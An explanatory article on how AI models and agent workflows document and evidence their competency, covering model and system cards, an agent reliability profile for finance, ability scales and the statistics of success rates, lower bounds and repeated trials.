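# Competency disclosure for AI models and multi-agent workflows: stating, evidencing and updating what they can and cannot do

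## What a competency record is and where the practice comes from

A competency record is a document or data file that states what tests have shown an AI system can do, under what conditions and how reliably, and gives the evidence. The system may be a single trained model, such as a language model, or a workflow in which several models and software tools pass work to one another. Buyers use these records to choose a system, operators to decide how closely to supervise it, and regulators to check what a supplier has promised. The records have no single format, and the information appears in model cards, system cards, FactSheets, service cards and the technical files that some laws require. "Competency disclosure", meaning the publication of such a record, is not a standard term. *A Case for Competent AI Systems* (Karlapalem, 2023) uses it only in passing, while noting that a lack of such disclosure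 makes system failures harder to understand.

Here is an invented entry for a model that reads invoices:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Read supplier, invoice number, date, currency and total, and enter them in a ledger |
| Conditions | One-page printed PDF invoices in English or German; a bookkeeper approves every payment |
| Result | All five fields correct on 1,164 of 1,200 invoices (97%), compared with bookkeepers' own entries |
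| Known failures | 36 invoices, one wrong field each: 21 credit notes entered as positive totals, 9 subtotals entered as totals, 6 others |
| Not tested | Handwriting, phone photographs, other languages |
| Version | Reader 2.3 with instruction text 14 |
| Date | 2 to 6 June 2026 |

Each row changes what the 97% means. The model got 5,964 of 6,000 fields right, so a supplier could print "99.4% accurate" from the same test by counting fields instead of invoices. Who can use the number depends on the test conditions, and a firm whose drivers photograph receipts with their phones learns almost nothing from it. Credit notes are a known weakness because the model fails on some of them, whereas nobody knows how it does on handwriting. The version and date tie the result to one piece of software at one time. Real records of this kind include the "AI Service Cards" that Amazon's cloud business launched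 for its customers (AWS, 2022). One of the first three covered a service that reads identity documents.

### Capability and competency

A supplier who advertises that a model "reads invoices" is describing a capability, which is something the system is able or meant to do, at least sometimes. The row with the 97% describes competency, which is what the system does successfully and reliably under stated conditions. Karlapalem, a computer scientist at IIIT Hyderabad, based a short concept note on this distinction and argued that trust in an AI system depends on spelling out its competency in detail. The note is a proposal and contains no experiments or formula for computing competency.

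Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two measures that quantify much the same gap. Suppose an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, succeeds on 75% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, and the chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is practically 100%, while the chance that all ten succeed is below 6%. A programmer who can discard bad suggestions may care only about the chance of at least one success, but a shop that lets the agent handle refunds needs to know the chance that every attempt succeeds.

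Even a reliable success rate doesn't show whether a system is competent *enough* unless there is a standard to compare it with. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), a paper on autonomous systems, uses a "competency standard" that human evaluators set from outside. The invoice reader's success rate might be high enough for drafting ledger entries but too low for paying bills unsupervised.

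Karlapalem's main illustration is a Texas lawsuit. James Liebman, a guest at a Houston motel, had used the sliding glass door of his room several times during the day. One night he opened it to fetch a road map from his car and left it open. His wife felt cold and shut it. He walked into the glass and suffered severe cuts. Karlapalem reads the case as one in which Liebman had the capability to avoid the door and believed he had the competency, but his competency failed.

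The example is clearer in the court's opinion than in the note. In *Scott v. Liebman*, Greenhill (1966) pointed out that all of Liebman's proven experience with the door was in daytime, and set aside earlier cases about fixed panes because this pane could move. Both the light and the door's position had changed since Liebman's last success. Stating the conditions of past success would expose the change in light, but only a fresh check could reveal the change in the door's position. Four judges dissented, partly because they held that anyone who opens a door must know it may not stay open. The majority held that the motel could have met its duty with a warning and had given none. The jury had cleared Liebman of carelessness, so a lapse of competency in Karlapalem's sense need not be the performer's fault. The ruling settles nothing about AI, but written records are meant to prevent the same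 dispute over whether the user should have guessed the limit or the supplier should have pointed it out.

In the note, Karlapalem also separates the competency of components from that of the whole system. A stemmer, a program that cuts words down to their roots, might be 92% accurate, but Karlapalem describes its competency by the circumstances in which it performs best rather than by accuracy alone. For the whole system, he considers whether data reach the right part in time, whether the actions of different parts fit together, and whether the result meets the goal. He adds that the least competent part limits the whole system.

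That last rule is a rough guide at best. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) notes that safe components can make an unsafe system, and unsafe components can sometimes make a safe one. A second program that catches misread totals could raise the invoice workflow above 97%. Two excellent programs could also make it fail if one writes dates day-first and the other reads them month-first.

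### From supplier declarations to system cards

Written claims about a product's tested behaviour long predate AI. In telecommunications, transport and other industries, suppliers issue declarations of conformity to assure customers that a product meets a standard, often voluntarily and based on their own tests. In August 2018, Arnold and colleagues at IBM Research proposed a similar declaration for AI services, called a FactSheet, covering purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. They chose to document services rather than models because a single service, such as speech-to-speech translation, may use several models.

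Two months later, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for each trained model in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. The model card has nine sections, including intended use, test data, results broken down by group or condition, and caveats. Its stated aims include telling users "what machine learning systems can and cannot do". One of the two worked examples, a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity, shows why a record has to name the model version tested. Version 1 did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Its makers then changed the model, and version 5 treated such words more evenly. A card for the wrong version would mislead users, especially if they relied on version 5's card while using version 1.

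The same month, DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, took a different approach. *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning, for systems that would assess their own competence as conditions change and report it to the people working with them. It gives the example of a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One has distinguished people from objects with 90% accuracy over more than 1,000 runs, and the other with 99% accuracy over fewer than 100. If each run counts as one recognition, the evidence favours the second car despite its shorter record, because one mistake in 99 runs gives a 95% confidence range that starts above 94%, while 100 mistakes in 1,000 give one that ends below 92%. The second car could still fail on a rare hazard that it never met in those 99 runs.

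One result of the programme bears on how long a record should be. In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) worked with an image-recognition network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated car. They generated 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk, night and other conditions, and built a second system to learn which conditions govern the network's success. An operator could then set a requirement, such as detecting 99% of obstacles in time "when sunny", and receive a suggested alternative when the network was likely to fall short. Forecasts of the network's performance scored 80% for fidelity when limited to a high-level summary of a few combinations of conditions, and 99% when they used everything the second system had learned. The scores measure the quality of the forecasts rather than the driving, and they come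 from the developers' own simulation, but they suggest that a two-page record of a model will also lose some accuracy. The programme has since ended, according to its archived page, DARPA's *CAML*.

System cards date from February 2022, when Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced one for the ranking of posts on Instagram. It argued that a card for each model gives an incomplete picture, because the same kind of image classifier may help remove harmful content in one product and recommend posts in another. The accompanying technical paper, *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022), named datasheets, FactSheets and model cards as forerunners. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, is mainly an account of safety problems and the measures against them, including usage policies, access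 controls and monitoring for abuse. Developers of large language models now usually use "system card" in this later sense, for a document about a released system with its safeguards and tests.

*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, groups datasheets, model cards and system cards together. It says they vary too much in breadth and depth for readers to compare systems.

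### Why a general-purpose model is harder to describe

The other worked example in the model card paper is a smile detector. It classifies a photograph of a face as smiling or not smiling, so it can be wrong in only two ways, and the card gives error rates for older and younger men and women. Even for this narrow task, the evaluation was incomplete because the test photographs had no labels for skin type. That gap is easy to identify, and a set of photographs with those labels would fill it.

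A general-purpose language model has no such closed list. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons. The range of tasks is wide and keeps changing, and the model's competency differs from one task to the next. Small changes in wording or context can alter the answer. The output is partly random, so the same request may succeed once and fail the next time. Users range from engineers to children and need different levels of detail. Even when the underlying model always gives the same output for the same input, an agent can take different steps each time because its environment changes.

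A reader also can't safely infer one ability from another. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Safety* (2026), called performance "jagged" because leading systems had achieved gold-medal scores on olympiad mathematics but still failed at some tasks that look simple. Skill at consolidated accounts is weaker evidence of skill at addition in a model than in a human bookkeeper, so somebody has to test the model's addition too. A record for a general-purpose model is therefore a list of tested claims with large gaps between them, and a reader can't tell from a gap whether the model has the untested ability.

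### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and applying a rule to judge the output. A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with a common scoring method, which lets people compare models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which presents a 2026 draft from the US standards institute, makes clear that benchmarks are only one kind of evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft's procedure in three stages: choose the objective and the benchmark, run the test, then analyse and report. Other evaluations rely on people. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 for weaknesses. The second international AI safety report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, warned of an "evaluation gap", meaning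 that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

Anthropic calls each attempt at a task in an evaluation a trial, and the logic that scores it a grader. A grader can check the wrong thing, such as whether an agent says it booked a flight rather than whether the airline's database holds a reservation. A grader can also be too narrow. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer.

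A model's harness is the software around it, which supplies instructions, tools and memory, carries out the model's requests and sets limits on them. Anthropic says explicitly that testing an agent means testing the harness and model together, so a success rate without a description of the harness omits part of what was tested. The invoice entry therefore names the instruction text as well as the version number.

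Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, more tools, more computing time or extra training. A poor score after a careless prompt may be due more to the prompt than to the model's ability. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes elicitation experiments among the steps of running an automated evaluation.

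The reader of a competency record, whatever its title, needs to know what is claimed, why they should believe it, and when it stops being true. The invoice entry states its claim fairly well but gives little evidence for it. A buyer learns that someone compared 1,200 invoices with bookkeepers' entries, but not who chose the invoices or whether the supplier ran the test. The entry also doesn't state when the claim stops being true, so a buyer who installs version 2.4, rewrites the instruction text or takes on a supplier whose invoices have an unusual layout can't tell from it whether the 97% still holds.

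## How to word a claim so that it can be tested

The invoice entry is fairly easy to test because the task is narrow and a bookkeeper's ledger shows the right answers. Claims about AI agents are often much broader. Suppose a supplier calls an agent "good at coding" and the agent then breaks a customer's website. The supplier can reply that the job was unusually hard, that the customer gave the agent too much access, or that someone should have reviewed the change. Each reply is compatible with the claim, which doesn't specify difficulty, access or review. A testable claim specifies such conditions in advance, so that some possible observation would prove it wrong.

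*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a detailed template for doing this. The working draft, dated September 2026, proposes an "Agent Reliability Profile" for every agent that a financial institution deploys. Three of its six authors belong to MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The authors say the next step is to compile Profiles for real agents.

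### The scope of a claim

The draft writes the scope of a claim about a deployment D as

S(D) = (T, O, A+, A−, C)

T is the autonomy tier, meaning how much the agent does on its own and who or what takes over when it can't continue. O is the operational design domain, the setting the agent is meant to work in. A+ and A− are the actions the agent may and may not take. C is the control envelope, which consists of the approvals, access limits, logs and other safeguards around the agent. A+ and A− count as one axis, so there are four axes.

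At the lowest tier, T0, the agent only reads or suggests. At T1 a person starts each action. At T2 the agent carries out multi-step tasks, but a person approves every material action. At T3 it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. At T4 it acts without anyone's approval at the time and must enter a tested safe state if it fails. A deployment whose limits or fallback are unspecified is labelled U, for "unprofiled", and its owner can make no reliability claim. The draft also sorts actions into twelve classes, roughly by how hard they are to undo, from reading data to moving money, filing reports with regulators, changing access rights and creating further agents.

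Much of this comes from automated driving. According to *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), people used "self-driving" for anything from driver assistance to high autonomy until the engineering society SAE introduced J3016, a standard whose six levels divide responsibility between human and machine. A level alone is not enough, because a car that drives itself on a dry motorway may not cope with a snowy village. J3016 therefore also includes the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes it as covering limits of environment, geography and time, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to AI agents in traffic management, and its list of what to specify also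 includes model and tool versions and excluded cases.

Hsu and colleagues add actions and controls because an agent can take a much wider range of actions than a car. An agent's domain is also harder to define. Maps and weather sensors can largely determine whether a car has left its domain, but nothing comparable marks the edge of "internal software development". The draft gives an open-ended list of 52 candidate uses in finance. Hsu and colleagues also expect the agent itself to notice when a request falls outside its domain and then to halt, refuse or pass the request to a person. They call this boundary detection and make it something to test.

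### "Good at coding", reworded

One of the draft's two worked examples is a coding agent that proposes changes through pull requests, which other people can review before anyone merges them into the main code.

| Element | Entry for the coding agent | What would falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| T | T2: plans and carries out multi-step coding work; a person approves every merge to a protected branch and every deployment | Approval logs show reviewers accepting changes by reflex |
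| O | Certain internal services, with their repositories, issue tracker, build pipeline and test suites | The agent carries on after a task takes it outside these services |
| A+ | Read code, run tests, draft code, open and comment on pull requests | Its credentials allow other classes of action, such as merging |
| A− | Merge, deploy, alter branch protection or access controls, change the pipeline's configuration, read secrets such as passwords | It attempts a catastrophic action during the test |
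| C | Human approval to merge, an access token with minimal rights, full logging | A documented control is missing from the running system |

A claim that an agent is not permitted to merge code is false if the agent's token allows merging, even if the agent has never merged anything. Checking the token's settings would reveal this, but a thousand clean runs could miss it. Hsu and colleagues describe a policy that specifies read-only access while the credential in use also allows writing.

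The list of prohibited actions gives testers specific behaviour to try to provoke, even though any action outside A+ already breaks the claim. Its test in the table comes from the example's floors, which are conditions the agent must meet whatever its average results. The agent must attempt no catastrophic action, must recognise the edge of its domain at a rate above a mandatory threshold, and must not leave its tools in a state from which they can't recover. The example doesn't define "catastrophic" or give a number for the threshold, so testers would have to settle both beforehand, including whether an attempt to read one password counts as catastrophic.

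The out-of-scope statement requires a separate assessment for use on customer-facing systems, for changes that touch access control or production deployment, and for any looser set of controls. The claim expires after one month, or sooner if the model, tools or controls change materially. The draft's other example is an agent that sorts alerts about possible financial crime. Its claim covers only two patterns, rapid movement of funds and "structuring", which usually means splitting payments to stay below a reporting limit. Terrorist financing, sanctions evasion and several other patterns are out of scope, as are other jurisdictions. The claim offers no evidence either way on whether the agent can handle these cases.

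The coding example leaves out whether the code works. The draft defines reliability as performance and containment together, and it recommends measuring task success over repeated runs, but the worked claim contains no success rate. An agent that opened only useless pull requests could satisfy every entry in the table, so the table reduces "good at coding" to "stays within bounds while coding". A bank would want to know whether the agent stays within bounds, but it would also want a claim about performance, such as this invented one: "The agent fixes at least 160 of 200 bug reports drawn at random from last year's tracker. A fix counts only if it passes tests the agent has not seen and a reviewer merges it unedited." The invoice entry gives a success rate but omits what else the model's ledger account lets it do.

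### When approval is a formality

Suppose the settings require a person to approve every merge, but the log shows that reviewers approve each one within seconds and never edit or reject any. The deployment is T2 according to its settings, but Hsu and colleagues would classify it as T3 because they assign the tier by what people actually do. They propose checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, and whether the screen names the resource the action will affect.

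These signs are ambiguous on their own. If 98% of an agent's proposals are right, even a careful reviewer rejects only about two in a hundred, and a month's log may hardly distinguish that person from someone who approves everything. The draft therefore adds a test in which reviewers occasionally receive a planted proposal that is materially wrong, which the system intercepts before it can take effect. However accurate the agent is, this test clearly distinguishes an attentive reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors from an inattentive one who catches 3. According to the draft, the thresholds still need validation in the field, and staff need protection against punitive use of the results.

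The agent may not even merit the T3 label. At T3 the fallback is a person who responds when the agent asks for help. An agent built for T2 may have no triggers for asking, because its designers relied on the approvals. It would then have the autonomy of T3 without the fallback, so U looks like a better fit under the draft's definitions.

The tier depends on the reviewers, so it can change even if the software doesn't. Reviewers who were careful in March may be approving by reflex in September. A vendor also can't certify the tier in advance, because it doesn't know how a customer's staff will behave.

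### What exactly the claim describes

Every entry in the table belongs to one installation. Hsu and colleagues want the installation's identity to include at least the model and version, the harness and its settings, the catalogue of tools, the credentials, the operating environment, the accountable owner and when this configuration was in force. For agents that work together, they also want it to include who may delegate what to whom. An agent in a test environment with read-only credentials poses a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems. A vendor's test results can support a claim about either installation but can't replace that claim.

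A model's name does not always settle even the first item on that list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products released in June, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5 went on general release with added classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, copying the model's abilities into another model, or frontier AI development. When the classifiers detect such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. The claim "good at finding security flaws" can therefore be true of Mythos 5 but misleading about Fable 5.

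What happens when a request triggers a classifier also depends on how the customer connects to Fable 5. The web, desktop and mobile apps automatically send the request to the older Opus 4.8 and show the user which model answered. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason, though developers can write their own fallback or switch on an automatic one. A coding agent built on the default settings might stop halfway through a security fix that the app would have finished with Opus 4.8. With the automatic fallback on, the agent's success rate would partly measure Opus 4.8's performance.

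Anthropic notes which of the two products it used for each test. Some of the biological and chemical tests used an earlier version with its harmlessness safeguards removed, rather than either final product. Anthropic expected that version's risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar to those of the final Mythos 5, but did not compare the two directly.

Two corrections that Anthropic made on 11 June, two days after publication, show why the time and the settings belong in the identity. The company had changed the safeguard against frontier AI development so that it, too, hands requests to an Opus model. The product's name stayed the same, so readers can't tell which behaviour a record covers if it says only "Fable 5". The other correction concerned the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends on an answer. The card first said that Fable 5 did best at "max"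 effort on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business, but it had done best at "high", so buyers can't assume that a higher setting gives a better result. Hsu and colleagues' list doesn't name the effort setting, although it would fit under the harness settings.

### Describing how demanding a task a model can handle

Some researchers describe a model by the difficulty of the tasks it can manage. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, explain the idea with the example of a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts is little help in predicting the next jump, but if we know the athlete can clear two metres, we can make a prediction for any height of the bar.

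*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-developed version, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which was built from 16,108 test questions from 20 existing benchmarks. The language model GPT-4o used written rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the task is. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. For each scale, the researchers then plot a model's success rate against the level of demand and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

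On the questions that mainly test natural science, Meta's model Llama-3.1-405B averaged 62% and had an ability score of 4.3. If testers repeated the level-5 questions 500 times, the average would fall below 40%, but the success rate at each level, and therefore the ability score, would stay the same. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, one model can score above 90% on easier tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on harder ones, so "good at reasoning" has no definite meaning without a difficulty level.

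A claim on such a scale can be tested because an ability of 4.3 implies a success rate well above 50% at level 3, which a fresh batch of level-3 questions could contradict. The scales can also be used to forecast results on individual questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand levels and measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. Averaged over 15 models, the predictor scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks left out of its training and 0.75 on entire benchmarks left out. Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, but the 2025 paper gives 0.88 and 0.87 for these models as scores on the ranking measure for familiar tasks, which does not mean that the predictor was right 88% of the time.

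The project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, says that ability profiles explain what language models "can and cannot do". That is too strong, because success half the time is a long way from competency in the sense of reliable success. The ability figure alone doesn't show where reliable success begins either. Suppose the success rate at demand level d follows the curve

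p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where a is the ability and k is the steepness. The rate reaches 95% at d = a − 2.94/k. Take two models with the same ability of 4.3. If k is 3, the model is 95% reliable up to level 3.3, and if k is 1, only up to level 1.4. (Both values of k are invented.) A competency record should therefore give the level at which the model reaches the reliability that the job requires, or print the whole curve.

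In 2025 the OECD published a trial version of a coarser set of scales for policymakers. It has nine scales, from language to robotic intelligence, each with five levels that lead up to full human equivalence. OECD (2026) maps them to occupations. The scales suit broad comparisons between AI and human work, but five levels for all of "problem solving" are too few to help a bank decide which bug reports to hand over to AI.

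### Claims about open-ended use

A Profile needs a defined domain, so it works poorly when nobody knows in advance what users will ask for. Some banks and technology firms now run platforms on which staff build their own agents, and Stripe's connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. Hsu and colleagues concede that a single Profile for such a platform would be too broad to constrain anything. They propose a separate claim about the platform's ceiling: no agent on it can exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a specified check, take actions outside a stated set, or reach data outside its authorised context. This claim is strong because one counterexample would refute it, but it covers only containment, not the quality of any agent's work.

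Ability scales help with unforeseen tasks, because anyone can rate a task's demands and compare them with the model's profile. But they leave out nearly everything else in the Profile. Prunty and colleagues note that their profiles describe models in isolation, whereas a deployed agent may have tools that make up for a weakness, such as a program that keeps track of things the model would forget. They also asked 410 employees which abilities their work requires, and acknowledge that an AI system may do the same work by other means. Their suitability scores rank systems against each other and don't give a probability of success. Ability scales also don't measure what a model tends to do. A coding agent may be able to find a password but never try to, and whether it respects a prohibition depends on that tendency. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) builds on ADeLe to measure such tendencies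 separately.

The Profile has no axis for task length or difficulty, which can greatly affect whether a model succeeds. *SkillHorizon* (2026) tested five models in seven simulated business environments with increasing workloads. In one of them, FieldOps, a Gemini model completed 96.7% of tasks in the 64K workload band and none in the 1M band, where a Grok model still completed 70%. A claim that the Gemini model can complete FieldOps tasks, with no workload stated, would be true of almost every task in the 64K band but none in the 1M band.

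A supplier could write such a limit into the domain entry, for example "bug reports that a competent developer would fix within an hour". ADeLe has a comparable scale, based on the time a fully competent person would need. But its questions are all text and few resemble an agent's work, so for now the supplier would have to measure the limit on its own tasks. The limit also helps only if someone can estimate a task's difficulty before the agent starts. A rater can do this for an exam question by reading it, but a one-line bug report may describe a bug that takes a week to fix.

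## Evidence that a model can do a task reliably

The invented claim about the coding agent was that it fixes at least 160 of 200 bug reports drawn at random from last year's tracker. If a tester draws 200 reports and the agent fixes 180, the observed rate is 90%, but another draw might have produced 172 or 187 fixes. A competency record should therefore give both the score and a lower bound, which is a success rate the agent meets or exceeds unless the tester was unusually lucky.

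### From a score to a lower bound

The tester has to define success before the first run. If the supplier drops the requirement that a reviewer merge each fix unedited after seeing the results, the score rises but the agent is no better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check.

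The sample of tasks matters just as much. Results on 200 bug reports show how well the agent does on those 200 and suggest how well it would do on similar ones. In February 2026, NIST published guidance on this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the guidance, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the larger population they represent. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because another set of questions might have been harder. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because the agent will be fixing new bugs.

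To find the lower bound, the tester asks how bad the agent could be and still get this result by luck. For x successes in n independent trials, the bound is the success rate p at which x or more successes would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05, summing from i = x to n

For 180 successes in 200 trials, the lower bound p is about 86%. Testers who always use this method will set the bound above the true rate in at most one test in 20. The supplier's wording would pass an agent that fixed exactly 160 reports, even though its lower bound would be only about 75%. The agent would have to fix 170 to support the claim of "at least 80%".

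The formula becomes much simpler when the agent never fails. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the results support the claim that it fails at most 1% of the time. Twenty trials without a failure leave a failure rate of 14% possible, even if they make an impressive demonstration. Supporting a claim of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

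These bounds hold only if the tester reports every test. Suppose a supplier tries ten versions of the instructions, each on 300 fresh tasks, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. Each version has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 39%. If the supplier publishes only that result, it is much weaker evidence than the formula suggests. To correct for this, the supplier can pick the best version and test it again on new tasks.

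### Why a repeat is worth less than a new task

Running each task several times is often cheaper than collecting new tasks. It is also necessary, because an agent can take different paths from the same starting point (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, *Beyond Component Testing*, 2026). But a tester learns less from ten attempts at one bug report than from one attempt at each of ten reports. If the agent doesn't understand the module that contains the bug, it will probably fail all ten times.

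Statisticians handle this with a correlation r between runs of the same task. It is 0 when runs are independent and 1 when every run of a task has the same outcome. With n runs in total and m runs per task, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If an agent runs 100 tasks ten times each, and the correlation between runs of the same task is r = 0.5, the 1,000 runs count as 1,000/5.5, or about 182, independent trials. If 900 runs succeed, the naive 95% interval is 90% plus or minus 1.9 percentage points, while the corrected one is plus or minus 4.4. Repeating the same 100 tasks more times adds little precision, because the effective sample can't exceed 100/0.5, or 200.

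If an agent succeeds in all 1,000 runs, the tester has no failures from which to estimate r. A cautious tester would then count tasks instead of runs and claim a failure rate of at most 3%. Treating the runs as independent would lower that limit to 0.3%.

In practice, a model's repeated runs on the same task are strongly correlated. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If runs were independent and the standard curve gave the right success rates, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. METR describes the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

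NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together and separate inconsistency on one question from differences between questions. A tester can use this breakdown to decide whether to add new questions or repeat existing ones. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions varied more in difficulty. New questions would therefore be more useful for the tables, and repeats would be more useful for the fallacies. The method needs more assumptions than a plain average, but it often gives narrower uncertainty intervals.

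### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time also depends on how failures are spread over tasks. An agent with a 90% chance on every task has a 0.9^8, or 43%, chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at one of them. But an average of 90% can hide very different agents:

| How an average of 90% arises | All 8 attempts succeed | At least 1 of 8 succeeds | Outcome consistency |
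|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 43% | almost 100% | 0.64 |
| Certain success on 80% of tasks, a coin toss on the rest | 80% | 99.9% | 0.80 |
| Certain success on 90% of tasks, certain failure on the rest | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

Retrying is pointless for the agent in the bottom row, but a user who learns which tasks it fails can give those tasks to someone else. The agent in the top row nearly always succeeds when it tries again, so retrying works if somebody can recognise a failure and the failed attempt did no damage.

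The last column uses a measure of consistency from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails every task also scores 1, so the measure means little without the success rate.

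Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose. Others measure whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of resources each time, and whether it copes with reworded instructions, renamed data fields and broken tools. The rest cover whether its confidence matches its results, and how often and how badly it breaks rules. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Over that period, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

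Most models performed well despite simulated technical faults, but many did worse when the researchers paraphrased the instructions. For the invented coding agent, a tester could check for this with little effort by having several people describe the same bug in their own words. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and no model newer than GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, so its scores may not hold for today's models, though its method is easier to apply to them.

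Rabanser and colleagues also combine consistency, predictability and robustness into one overall score, but exclude safety because an average would hide rare disasters. The floors that Hsu and colleagues propose also apply regardless of the average. An average can also hide a weakness in any other dimension that a job depends on. For example, if a bank needs identical treatment for identical customers, an agent's robustness does not make up for its inconsistency.

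### Weighting by the buyer's own work

A lower bound on the success rate holds for the mix of tasks in the test. The buyer's operational profile, which is the mix of task types the buyer will give the system, may be different. The invoice reader got 1,164 of 1,200 invoices right, which gives a lower bound of about 96%. Suppose 60 of the 1,200 were credit notes and the model got 21 of them wrong. Its success rate would then be 65% on credit notes and 98.7% on the other 1,140 invoices.

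Now a wholesaler wants to use the reader, and 20% of its documents are credit notes. The expected success rate is the average for each type, weighted by its share:

0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 98.7% = 92%

The uncertainty needs the same weights. With w for each type's share, p for its success rate and n for the number tested, the standard error is

√( Σ w² · p(1 − p) / n )

This comes to about 1.3 percentage points, and subtracting 1.645 times that gives a lower bound of about 90%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 60 credit notes, so the wholesaler should ask for a test on more credit notes rather than another thousand ordinary invoices.

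Weighting can't correct for a document type that nobody tested. If one document in ten is a phone photograph and the rest follow the wholesaler's mix, the lower bound falls to about 81%, because the reader might fail on every photograph. That is probably too pessimistic, but the test results don't support a higher figure.

### Time horizons

METR uses the time a task takes a human expert as a measure of its difficulty. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes an average of the successful times. Agents then attempt the same tasks. For each agent METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time t:

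p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is as likely to succeed as to fail, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as

h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

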